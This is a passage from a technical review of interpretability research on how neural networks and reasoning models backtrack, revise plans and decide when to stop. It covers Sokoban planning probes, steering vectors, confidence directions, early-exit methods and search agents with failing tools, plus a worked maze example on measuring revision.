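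Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two kinds of trace. As the share of swapped traces rose, accuracy first fell and later recovered. The researchers infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. The dip could also occur if a model relies on its trace when most training traces match their problems, and learns another method only when nearly all of them are useless.

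Their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on general text, gives the clearest sign that a trace's content can matter. They fine-tuned it on Wilson mazes and tested it on mazes with longer corridors. It solved 99.3 per cent after training on matching traces, 76.6 per cent after swapped traces and 78.2 per cent after plans alone, so only matching traces helped more than having no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main findings because the model trained on swapped traces far outperformed the model before fine-tuning, but so did the model trained on plans alone. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on matching traces did worse than the one trained on plans alone, solving 53.4 per cent compared with 61.5 per cent.

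Trace length is also informative only on familiar problems. For the smaller Wilson model, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Given 100 grids with no maze in them, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. It had learned roughly how long a search through a Wilson maze should be, but had not learned to stop when a trivial search was finished.

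To find out whether a model uses its trace, an experimenter would have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The experimenter could give the model trained on matching traces a complete trace from another maze and let it write only the plan. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the model normally depends on the trace, although the unfamiliar input might also have disrupted it. A cleaner test would make a smaller edit, so that the trace leads to a different route of equal length. If the model then printed that route, this would show that the trace influences the plan.

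Countdown needs a different test because the solution is part of the trace. The last operation has to use the numbers left by the earlier ones, so the model needs the successful branch to reach the answer, but it may not need the failed ones. An experimenter could delete a failed branch and let the model continue from the node it had returned to. If the model uses the written failure to avoid repeating it, it should now enter that branch more often. If it goes on to the same next branch as before, writing out the failed branch made no difference to its choice, and it may have settled on the next branch in its activations before it wrote that the first had failed.

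## Reasoning models: what precedes a reversal, and whether they stop

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is a language model that learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Unlike models trained on search traces, it isn't shown how a search algorithm backtracks, yet it writes "Wait" in the middle of a solution and tries something else. Smaller "distilled" models learn to backtrack by imitating text that R1 has written. Experiments on them can show how a model backtracks, but not how reinforcement learning produces this behavior.

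Reasoning models have no source algorithm to compare their text with, so researchers look in the activations for signals that come before a reversal or a stop. Such a signal is present if the activations contain the information in any form, readable if a probe of a given kind can extract it, and used if the model's behaviour depends on it. A signal may be readable but unused, as some of the Sokoban probes suggested, or present but not readable by a given kind of probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict R1's final answer partway through its reasoning. Linear probes on a single token's activations performed near chance, but probes that pooled activations over the text so far succeeded.

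### A direction that makes a model write "Wait"

Researchers often test whether a signal is used by adding a steering vector to the activations while the model writes. One way to find such a vector is the difference of means. The experimenter averages the activations at positions shortly before the model backtracks, then subtracts the average over all sampled positions:

v = mean(h before a reversal) − mean(h at all sampled positions)

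Steering replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v comes from subtracting activations at other positions from activations just before a reversal. This cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves what is distinctive about the positions before a reversal, including features that accompany a reversal without causing it.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used this method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled version of the ordinary language model Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o marked where the model backtracked in 300 reasoning traces. The most effective vectors came from layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the reversal, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

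Ward and colleagues then ran the same text through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a second vector from its activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and random vectors with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

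The base model only read this text, so its vector probably represents something about the text, perhaps that a claim looks doubtful. If so, the cue is present in both models, but only the fine-tuned one has learned to backtrack in response to it. Projecting the vector onto the model's output vocabulary doesn't favour "wait" or "but", so the vector doesn't simply promote the word "Wait".

The measure of backtracking is the weakest part of the study. Ward and colleagues measured it as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". A model that writes "Wait, that's right" therefore scores the same as one that writes "wait" and abandons its method, while one that writes "Alternatively" and starts again scores zero. They compared the measure with the judgments of people and of GPT-4o and found it acceptable, but it still only counts words that signal a reversal, not what the model does next. The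 base model may also score low only because it rarely writes these words.

Random noise also raised the share of "Wait", but by less than the vector did. The direction is active throughout ordinary text, where it doesn't reliably predict reversals. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several cues the model combines.

### Confidence and commitment

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens just after a model proposes an answer and could stop, using three models with 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions. When the model went on to propose an answer again, the next word was one such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" at least half the time, compared with about 2 per cent of the time or less after the last proposal. They therefore measure backtracking as the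 probability that the next token is such a word.

Most of these words don't lead to a different answer. In 84 to 89 per cent of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. The measure therefore mostly reflects how likely the model is to recheck its answer, and only occasionally how likely it is to change it.

Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence direction and a commitment direction from the model's activations. For the confidence direction, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. Around the layers where the confidence direction had the most effect on backtracking, the average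 cosine similarity between the two was 0.028, and it never exceeded 0.122. Moving the activations along one direction therefore hardly changes their position along the other.

The table shows how far each direction could move the two behaviours, as the difference between steering down and steering up.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Confidence rating, confidence direction | Confidence rating, commitment direction |
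|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction does, but the commitment direction has little effect on stated confidence. This is expected if confidence influences the decision to commit, which then influences the next word, because changing a later stage wouldn't affect an earlier one. The vocabulary each direction favours fits this order. In Olmo, the confidence direction runs from words like "questionable" to words like "flawless", and the commitment direction runs from words like "However" and "But" to the start of the marker that ends the reasoning.

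However, the comparison favours the confidence direction, because Cheng and colleagues tried to change the rating by steering at the last token of the rating question, where they had computed that direction. They had computed the commitment direction at the end of a proposal, so it may have no role at the rating question. A fairer test would add the commitment direction at the proposal and then ask for the rating.

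Steering also changed how long the models reasoned. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence from an earlier proposal onwards, the models made 4.18 fewer further proposals and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average. Lowering it added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little, which is expected if most of the extra text rechecks the same answer. Raising confidence from the first token did more harm, reducing Olmo's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent when steering began after 5,000 tokens. These differences may amount to only a few answers, but they are consistent with the idea that doubt is more useful early in a solution.

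A direction that controls backtracking under steering may not control it normally. Without steering, the correlation between a proposal's position along the confidence direction and whether the model committed was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen. It was zero in the distilled model, although steering changed that model's backtracking the most. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after writing that they have spent long enough on the problem.

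### Does doubt come before the reversal?

Boppana and colleagues looked for a link between doubt and reversals without steering the model. They had a language model label the steps at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation, and used their probe to track R1's confidence in its answer. In 215 of 522 runs on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, this measure never fell below 90 per cent. Those runs had 20 labelled steps per thousand, compared with 45 in the other runs. For backtracking alone, the rates were 1 and 3 per thousand.

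They claim in their abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but these rates support only a weaker claim. If runs in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of all turns would occur in runs where the probe was confident throughout.

The order of events is also unclear. When R1 answered the factual questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common within ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, another reasoning model, the reconsideration tended to come before the change in confidence. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold. A written reversal could therefore reflect a change that has already happened, help cause one, or do neither.

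In one selected example, the text and the probe's prediction do change together. R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer.

Countdown, a number game, provides better causal evidence of how a model detects failure. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the game with R1's training recipe and found weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect". Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers, so it relies on the information those heads carry. But checking a Countdown answer only requires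 comparing a number with the target, and the result doesn't show how the model chooses what to try after a failure.

### A plan before and after reasoning

Like the Huginn study, these experiments track answers and don't observe a plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to observing one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with the whole grid visible as text. They then trained small transformers to predict the agent's next ten actions from its activations at three tokens, either just before it began to reason or just after it finished. Each transformer predicted all ten actions at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones.

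The best decoder predicted the first action correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases from activations before reasoning, and in 66.5 per cent from activations after it. The later activations also gave better predictions of the first two, three and four actions. For five or more actions, the earlier activations gave better predictions, but accuracy was low, at 7.3 per cent for five actions and 3.8 per cent for seven. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the longer route towards the next move.

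The baseline for these figures is random guessing among four directions, which would get five actions right about 0.1 per cent of the time. This baseline is weak because a decoder that knew only the rough direction of the goal could do much better. If the goal were below and to the right, guessing between those two moves would get five actions right 3.1 per cent of the time. The activations do contain a rough map, from which a separate probe could identify about 75 per cent of squares before reasoning and 60 per cent afterwards. The decoder may therefore have inferred part of the route from the map rather than read a stored plan.

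The improvement on the first action also has a simple explanation, since the agent was about to write that action. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show that a probe that seems to detect a decision may instead be detecting the next word. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic task with several candidate answers, training probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate that the model was about to name in 96.6 per cent of cases, but its final answer in only 22.1 per cent, close to the chance level of 18.6 per cent.

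However, when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the difference is unknown. This second setting is closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, whose probes often identified the answer long before the model output it.

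The grid experiment doesn't show that the agent revised a plan. Like the Sokoban probes, the decoder learned to predict what the agent eventually did, so low accuracy before reasoning could mean that the agent had a different plan, an incomplete one or none. Longer plans became harder to decode after reasoning, but this could be because the agent had written the route in its reasoning and no longer needed it at the tokens the decoder read. To show revision, an experiment would need to decode one complete route before reasoning and a different one afterwards in the same episode, ideally with a wall added to block the first route.

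It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes decode. Arghal and colleagues replaced the agent's activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's choice only when they edited every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Editing single layers at the kind of tokens the probes read had no effect.

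### Knowing that an answer is right

A signal that an answer is correct could be used to decide when to stop reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces into sections that each ended in an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. For a distilled model with 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy would be less informative, because 77 per cent of the answers were correct and a probe that always predicted "correct" would therefore be right 77 per cent of the time.

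The probe's scores on MATH were also well calibrated, with an average gap of 3 percentage points between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. The gap was 28 points on harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A threshold chosen on familiar problems could therefore be quite wrong on difficult ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then ended the reasoning at the first answer that the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent and the model wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens. At 0.85, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the model wrote 24 per cent fewer tokens. They also tried stopping after a fixed number of answers. For the same number of tokens, this reached about 82.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.4 per cent using the probe.

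They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information. The experiment shows that the information can be read from the model and would be useful for stopping, but not that the model ignores it. The model might use the same signal but require more certainty before it stops. Training that rewards only correct answers also gives a model no incentive to save tokens, because further checking carries no penalty and occasionally finds a mistake.

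Other stopping methods rely on different signals. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a probe to detect whether the model has already written the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) has the model assess whether its reasoning so far is sufficient whenever it shows signs of reflecting. *Prune to Probe* (2026) uses a controller that briefly intervenes on activations associated with continuing and tests whether the model's decision is stable. The paper also warns that stability doesn't indicate correctness. A model can be firmly settled on a wrong answer, and stopping it then removes any chance of a correction.

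### Checks that change nothing

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when models settle on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence. In most traces, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence, and Scalena and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

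Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a confident answer that they later dropped. GPT-OSS-20B's traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without them (688 tokens versus 306). The method therefore detects real changes of answer without counting words like "Wait". After the boundary, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but their answers stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues also altered 20 per cent of the numbers either before or after the boundary. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the earlier numbers were altered and in 95 per cent when the later ones were. The two tests were not equivalent, because the model still had its intact earlier work in context when the later numbers were altered, but had to answer at once, with no chance to detect the mistake, when the earlier ones were. Altering an early number and letting the model continue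 would test whether its later checks can catch an error.

A check that changes nothing may still have been worth making, because it could have found an error. Scalena and colleagues locate the boundary using the finished trace, which isn't available during reasoning. Early exit is a better test of waste because the decision to stop uses only the information available at that moment. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary and stopped the reasoning there, which saved up to 55 per cent of tokens with little loss of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues saved 68 per cent on the factual questions and 50 per cent on the science questions while keeping 97 per cent of R1's accuracy. Many of the checks were therefore avoidable, though some were useful.

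### Judging a source useless and searching on

Studies of early exit have to infer a model's assessment of its own progress, but Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents for it directly in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Seven language-model agents answered questions by searching a small set of paragraphs, with at most eight actions per question. The experimenters made the search tool return paragraphs from unrelated questions throughout, for only the first one to three results, from the third result onwards, or not at all.

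After each result, Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked the agent whether that result was useful. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't influence the agent's next action. Where they recorded these judgments, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions, including Qwen3-8B, which did so on 1 of 292.

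To test whether stopping would have helped, the experimenters returned to the same point and made the agent answer immediately. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were then right 15 to 17 per cent of the time, compared with at most 7 per cent when they continued. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when forced to answer, but answered only one of them when left alone. The agents' own forecasts don't explain the difference. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B forecast a better chance of success from answering now than from continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them.

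A model that calls the last result useless may still have reason to try another query, since the tool might recover. The original instructions also didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing was not obviously a mistake. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore tested adding this information to the instructions, along with permission to answer from memory.

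They measured the effect with Δ, the chance of answering when every result so far had seemed useless minus the chance at the same step when the latest had seemed useless but an earlier one useful. Δ is positive if the agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if its stopping depends only on the step number. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent with some useful evidence has more reason to answer.

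| Model | No help | Permission to use memory | Permission and stated budget | Forced answer after five useless judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.33 |

Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but indiscriminately. On 55 per cent of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result. The other two small models hardly changed.

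With a stated budget, the three small models did answer, but mostly on the last action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving success. This manipulation tests whether a model stops because of a deadline or in response to evidence, and the studies of pacing in Sokoban have no such test. Waiting for a known deadline is sensible if queries carry no penalty, but the small models still waited when each query carried a penalty of one twentieth of the reward for a correct answer.

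Showing the small models a running count of their "useless" judgments didn't make them stop either. The values in the last column are positive by design, because there the surrounding program left the agent no action except to answer. But average success also rose, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points, in the four models in the table and in Claude Haiku 4.5. The judgments were therefore accurate enough to base a stopping decision on, although the agents rarely did so themselves.

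Agents can also respond to a useless result by switching tools. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues added a slower backup search, both Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result from a tool that failed throughout. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 per cent of questions by the fourth action. Reasoning before each action didn't make Qwen3-32B base its stopping on evidence either. With a failing tool, it answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 11 per cent when the mode was off. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of questions when the tool would have recovered after two failures.

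## Measuring revision and halting against a reference search

Zhang, Wan and colleagues decided in advance when their search tool would fail and when it would recover, so they could count how often an agent gave up too early. Few other studies define the right moment to give up in advance, and their percentages measure different things. Huginn reversed its answer in 32 per cent of all runs. In the Sokoban network, forcing a negative value to be positive blocked 85.1 per cent of the long-term removals that the experimenters had already selected. These two figures can't be used to compare how often the networks backtrack.

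### Events, standards and controls

To measure revision or halting, an experimenter needs a rule for what counts as one, a standard to check it against, and a control condition without the suspected cause. The table lists all three for the main cases.

| Case | Event | Standard | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban arrows (Bush and colleagues) | Arrows shift to another route and stay there | The agent's own later moves | Probes on the raw board; random edits; walls added or removed |
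| Sokoban path channels (Taufeeque and colleagues) | A path activation more than halves in one step after a neighbour turns negative | None outside the network | The same step with the negative value made positive |
| Sokoban pacing (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The player returns to an earlier position without moving a box | The agent's own later moves | Steps at the same times outside cycles; thinking steps instead of walking |
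| Simulated walks in small mazes | The next move follows or departs from the simulated one | Whether the walk reached the goal | A successful and a failed walk from the same state |
| Thinker | A reset in the agent's log | The predicted return of the abandoned route | Routes that the agent continued |
| Maze networks | None during the run | A dead-end filling program | Mazes with loops |
| Huginn | A new answer leads for three passes and is the final one | The correct answer | Unrelated wrong options; no correct option |
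| Written A* traces | A line that breaks the rules of A* | A program that replays the trace | Traces from other mazes |
| Reasoning models | A word such as "Wait", or a changed answer when the reasoning is cut short | The final or the correct answer | Random vectors; altered numbers |
| Search with a failing tool | The agent answers | Success when forced to answer at the same point | Tools that recover after a set number of failures |

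The agent's own later moves are a poor standard for judging revisions because a bad revision can still match them. Suppose the network starts with a route that would solve the level, replaces it with one that traps a box, and acts on the second. The later arrows match what the agent does, so F1 rises even though the plan has got worse. An experimenter could avoid this by running the decoded plan in a simulator after every tick, using a short program to fill in the walking between pushes, and recording whether the plan solves the level.

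The choice of event also affects which revisions are detected. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the length of a plan by adding up the unbroken chains of arrows that start at a box. On the backtrack level, the failed path had grown from the target, so this measure would have missed both its growth and its retreat. The rule for the 512-level test can miss gradual declines. For example, it doesn't count a path that fades from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.35, because the path never loses more than half its activation in one step. The stated rule also sets no minimum, so it counts a drop from 0.02 to 0.009.

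### Thinking steps and A* nodes

Taufeeque and colleagues made the one direct comparison between the DRC's computing time and a conventional search. For each level, they plotted the number of thinking steps the network needed to solve it against the number of positions A* expanded. They write in the main text that the two don't correlate, but in the graph's caption they mention a weak correlation towards the end. They give no coefficient in either place. They cite the result in support of their low-confidence conclusion that the network doesn't search, but add that it may search with a different heuristic.

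In an appendix to their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic that decides which states to expand, and a value function that decides which plan to choose. Algorithms with all four can still expand very different states. A* ranks states by estimated total cost, the chess engine Stockfish relies on rules for ordering and pruning moves, and Monte Carlo tree search uses a formula that combines the results of earlier simulations with a policy's preferences. The number of expanded states depends heavily on the heuristic, so a poor match with A* is mainly evidence that the agent doesn't choose which states to expand the way A* does.

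The heuristic in this comparison, the summed distance from the boxes to their nearest targets, was also crude. It ignored walls, the player's walking and the fact that two boxes can't share a target. Suppose two boxes each stand one square from the same target, and the only other target is ten squares from both. The heuristic gives 2, but the boxes need at least 11 pushes. A* must examine every position it reaches whose estimated total solution length is below the true length. A heuristic that assigned each box its own target would start at 11 and usually leave far fewer positions to examine, so the node count depends on the heuristic as well as the level.

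A* expands one board state at a time, whereas a DRC updates every square on each tick. With three choices at each step, a tree of depth 5 has 243 endpoints and a tree of depth 10 has 59,049. A search that visits endpoints one by one does 243 times as much work on the deeper tree, but a search that extends every branch at once needs only twice as many passes. The parallel search's running time would therefore track solution length much more closely than node count. Levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer optimal solutions, which is consistent with parallel search but only weak evidence for it, because any process that builds a route square by square takes longer on a longer route.

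Thinking steps are an imprecise measure of how much computation a level needs, because the agent also computes while it walks. It may run for many ticks before the first important push even on a level it solves without thinking steps. A better test would run several reference searches on the same levels, including breadth-first search, A* with a stronger heuristic, and a search that extends each box's route from both ends. The experimenter could then compare levels with equally long solutions and check which node count or depth best predicts the ticks needed.

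### A constructed example

An experimenter also needs to compare the order of events, because node counts don't show how a plan changes. The following maze and its numbers are invented. The start S is next to a junction J. One corridor from J runs through P and Q to a dead end at R, and the other runs through U to the goal G. A probe reads the network's plan after every tick, and the table compares these readings with three simple processes.

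| Tick | Decoded plan | Depth-first search | Dead-end filling (open squares) | Winner-takes-all switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S J | S J | S J P Q R U G | S J |
| 1 | S J P | S J P | S J P Q U G | S J P |
| 2 | S J P Q | S J P Q | S J P U G | S J P Q |
| 3 | S J P Q R | S J P Q R | S J U G | S J P Q R |
| 4 | S J P Q | S J P Q | S J U G | S J Q R U |
| 5 | S J U | S J P | S J U G | S J R U G |
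| 6 | S J U G | S J | S J U G | S J U G |
| 7 | S J U G | S J U | S J U G | S J U G |
| 8 | S J U G | S J U G | S J U G | S J U G |

The decoded plan reaches the dead end at tick 3 and switches branches at tick 5, so its revision delay is 2 ticks. It is complete at tick 6, and the agent acts on it at tick 9, so its halting delay is 3 ticks.

In this version of depth-first search, each tick adds or removes one square. The search removes R, Q and P in that order before adding U. Dead-end filling removes the same squares in the same order, but it starts immediately because the walls around R are visible from the beginning. All three squares are closed by the time a path could have reached R. A winner-takes-all switch starts at the junction, where P loses to U. Q and R then fade because they have lost their support, at an assumed rate of one square per tick in the table.

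The decoded plan matches none of these exactly. Its growth along the corridor counts against dead-end filling, and the early loss of R counts against a switch alone. But P and Q disappear between the same two readings, so the record doesn't show which went first. Reading the plan after each of a DRC's three layers, instead of once per tick, might show the order. The record would also fit a mixture, in which a retreat from R weakens the path until U becomes the stronger option at J. Taufeeque and colleagues describe such a mixture on the backtrack level.

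Measuring the revision delay for dead ends of several lengths would give a clearer answer than measuring it for one. With one change per tick, depth-first search has delays of 4, 7 and 10 for dead ends of three, six and nine squares. A network might remove several squares per tick, so the experimenter should check whether the delay grows with length rather than how large it is. If the network instead switches paths directly at the junction, the delay need not grow. Dead-end filling has no revision delay because no path ever enters the dead end.

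A DRC(3,3) can act only on every third tick, so a halting delay of 3 here means that the agent passed up one chance to act. If the plan had been complete at tick 7, the agent could not have acted before tick 9, and a delay of 2 would have been unavoidable. "Acting" must mean making the first move that commits the agent to the route, because a DRC outputs a move on every step. A delay beyond the unavoidable part isn't necessarily wasteful, because although the experimenter knows at tick 6 that the route is right, the network may need more ticks to check it or to pass it to the channels that select the next move.

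### What the counts can show

Suppose the experimenter now finds 30 mazes in which the decoded plan enters a dead end, and the network drops 24 of these plans before it acts. The estimated rate at which the network corrects such plans in time is 80 per cent. This rate doesn't show that the network drops the plans because of the dead ends, since it might drop most of its early plans wherever they lead. The rate also doesn't measure skill at solving mazes, because a network that never planned a route into a dead end would contribute no cases.

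The experimenter also counts all revisions and finds 36, of which 24, or 67 per cent, follow a dead end. This share depends on the choice of mazes. If the experimenter adds 60 mazes without dead ends and the network revises its plan once in 12 of them, the share falls to 24 of 48, or 50 per cent, although the network is the same. The revisions that do not follow a dead end may be switches to a shorter route, choices between equal routes, or errors by the probe.

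To test whether the dead ends cause the network to drop its plans, the experimenter opens the far end of each one so that the corridor reaches the goal. The network then drops 6 of 30 plans, down from 24. At this base rate of 20 per cent, it would have dropped about 6 of the original 24 anyway, so the dead ends account for the other 18. The difference of 60 percentage points is the best evidence of the three that failure triggers revision. Treating the two groups as independent samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 75 points.

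Even this control changes two things in a network that plans from both ends, because opening the corridor removes the failure and also lets a path from the goal enter and support the plan. Opening it onto a long detour to the goal would delay that support. Only the order of the squares can show whether the plan retreated from R to J or was completely replaced, since none of the three percentages separates these cases.

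### Errors in the reading

The order in which squares vanish is reliable only if the probe is accurate. Suppose the probe misreads each square 5 per cent of the time, independently. It will then get at least one square wrong in a ten-square path about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Comparing two readings is more error-prone, because an unchanged square appears to change whenever exactly one of the readings is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. A stable ten-square plan would therefore appear to change 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.905¹⁰).

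A persistence rule reduces such false alarms by counting a square as gone only after several consecutive readings show it absent. If two readings are required, a stable ten-square path still produces at least one false disappearance in about 29 per cent of 15-tick records, and requiring a third reduces this to about 1.5 per cent. But in the constructed maze R is present only at tick 3, so applying the same rule to arrivals would imply that the plan never reached the dead end. The evidence that R vanished before Q also rests on one reading, at tick 4. Longer dead ends would help, as would repeating the test on rotated and reflected copies of the maze and averaging the order over all of them.

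Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a probe misreads a slowly changing activation, it will probably repeat the mistake on the next tick, and a persistence rule will accept the error. Some activations change meaning within a step. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, one channel marks the player's square at the first tick and signals a move to the left at the last. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last tick of each step. If they applied the same probes to all fifteen extra ticks, some apparent changes of plan between ticks might be changes in how the network encodes the plan. Comparing the same tick in successive steps or training a separate probe for each tick would avoid this.

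Taufeeque and colleagues also found that many channels store the board shifted by a square, with the shift varying between channels, and they corrected for this before drawing their maps. Without the correction, a path that turned from a box-down channel into a box-right channel could seem to break at the corner or stop one square short of a wall.

Experimenters should test a probe on levels that weren't used to train it. Bush and colleagues did this, but Taufeeque and colleagues selected their probes' settings on a validation set of 20 per cent of the time steps from the hard levels. If neighbouring steps from the same level were divided between the training and validation sets, the score would overstate how well a probe works on new levels, because the plan hardly changes from one step to the next. For revision, the test set should also include plans that the network later dropped, with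 labels that don't come from its final moves. In the constructed maze, the experimenter could create such a case by writing the path through P, Q and R into the activations, then check whether the probe detects it.

A held-out test can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Taufeeque and colleagues argue in their later paper that the earlier Sokoban probes gave weight both to the path channels and to channels that only correlate with the plan. If so, an arrow might vanish because a correlated channel changed, even though the plan stayed the same. To test for this in the example, the experimenter could restore P, Q and R at tick 5, suppress U, and see whether the agent walks into the corridor more often than it does after random edits.

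### How much revision is right

An agent that corrected all 30 dead-end plans wouldn't necessarily get more reward. Walking into the three-square dead end and back wastes six moves, which lose 0.6 at a penalty of 0.1 per step. The six plans that the network failed to drop lose 3.6 in total. One more step of thinking in every maze would lose 3.0, so it would be worthwhile if it corrected all six plans, but not if it corrected only four, which would save 2.4. The calculation is different in Sokoban when a wrong push can't be undone.

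For plans that break after an agent has started to carry them out, Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule from the costs of each response. The plan has *n* remaining actions, and *d* is the share of them that the damage reaches. The values of repairing, replanning and abandoning are

U_repair(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n

U_replan = V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n

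U_abandon = W

Here V is the value of the best plan now available, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, and c_R and c_P are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan. The terms δ_R and δ_P measure how much repairing and replanning change the old plan, per action. The stability penalty σ is the harm each unit of change does to people or other agents relying on the plan. W is the value of giving up, for instance by handing the task to a person.

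The value of repair falls as *d* grows, while the value of replanning stays the same. If the two values cross, the agent should repair below the crossing point and replan above it, unless giving up is worth more. With Tewari's illustrative numbers and no stability penalty, the crossing point is about 0.32. A stability penalty of 0.25 raises it to about 0.65, so an agent should still repair a plan when half of it is damaged.

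The damage depends on how the actions depend on one another. If R(G) is the number of ordered pairs in which one action relies on another, directly or through a chain, breaking a random action affects on average

1 + R(G)/n

actions, including itself. For a single chain of 40 actions this is 20.5, and for four separate chains of ten it is 5.5. A Sokoban plan with four independent box routes would resemble the separate chains, so an obstacle on one route would usually call for a repair. If each box has to wait for the previous one, the plan is closer to a single chain, and replacing all of it makes sense after less initial damage.

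Tewari supports the theory with proofs and numerical checks but ran no experiments with agents. The closest evidence is a travel-planning study, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared full replanning, hierarchical repair and local editing on 500 itineraries with one disruption and 200 with several at once. In Tewari's summary, repair methods kept 86 to 92 per cent of an itinerary and replanning kept 57 to 65 per cent. Replanning succeeded more often than hierarchical repair only when there were several disruptions and the strongest language model did the planning. Tewari fitted none of the theory's parameters to these results, so they illustrate the threshold without testing where it lies. Some of the single-disruption cases had no feasible solution. Tests of internal plans need such cases too, because without them an agent that never gives up is not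 penalised.

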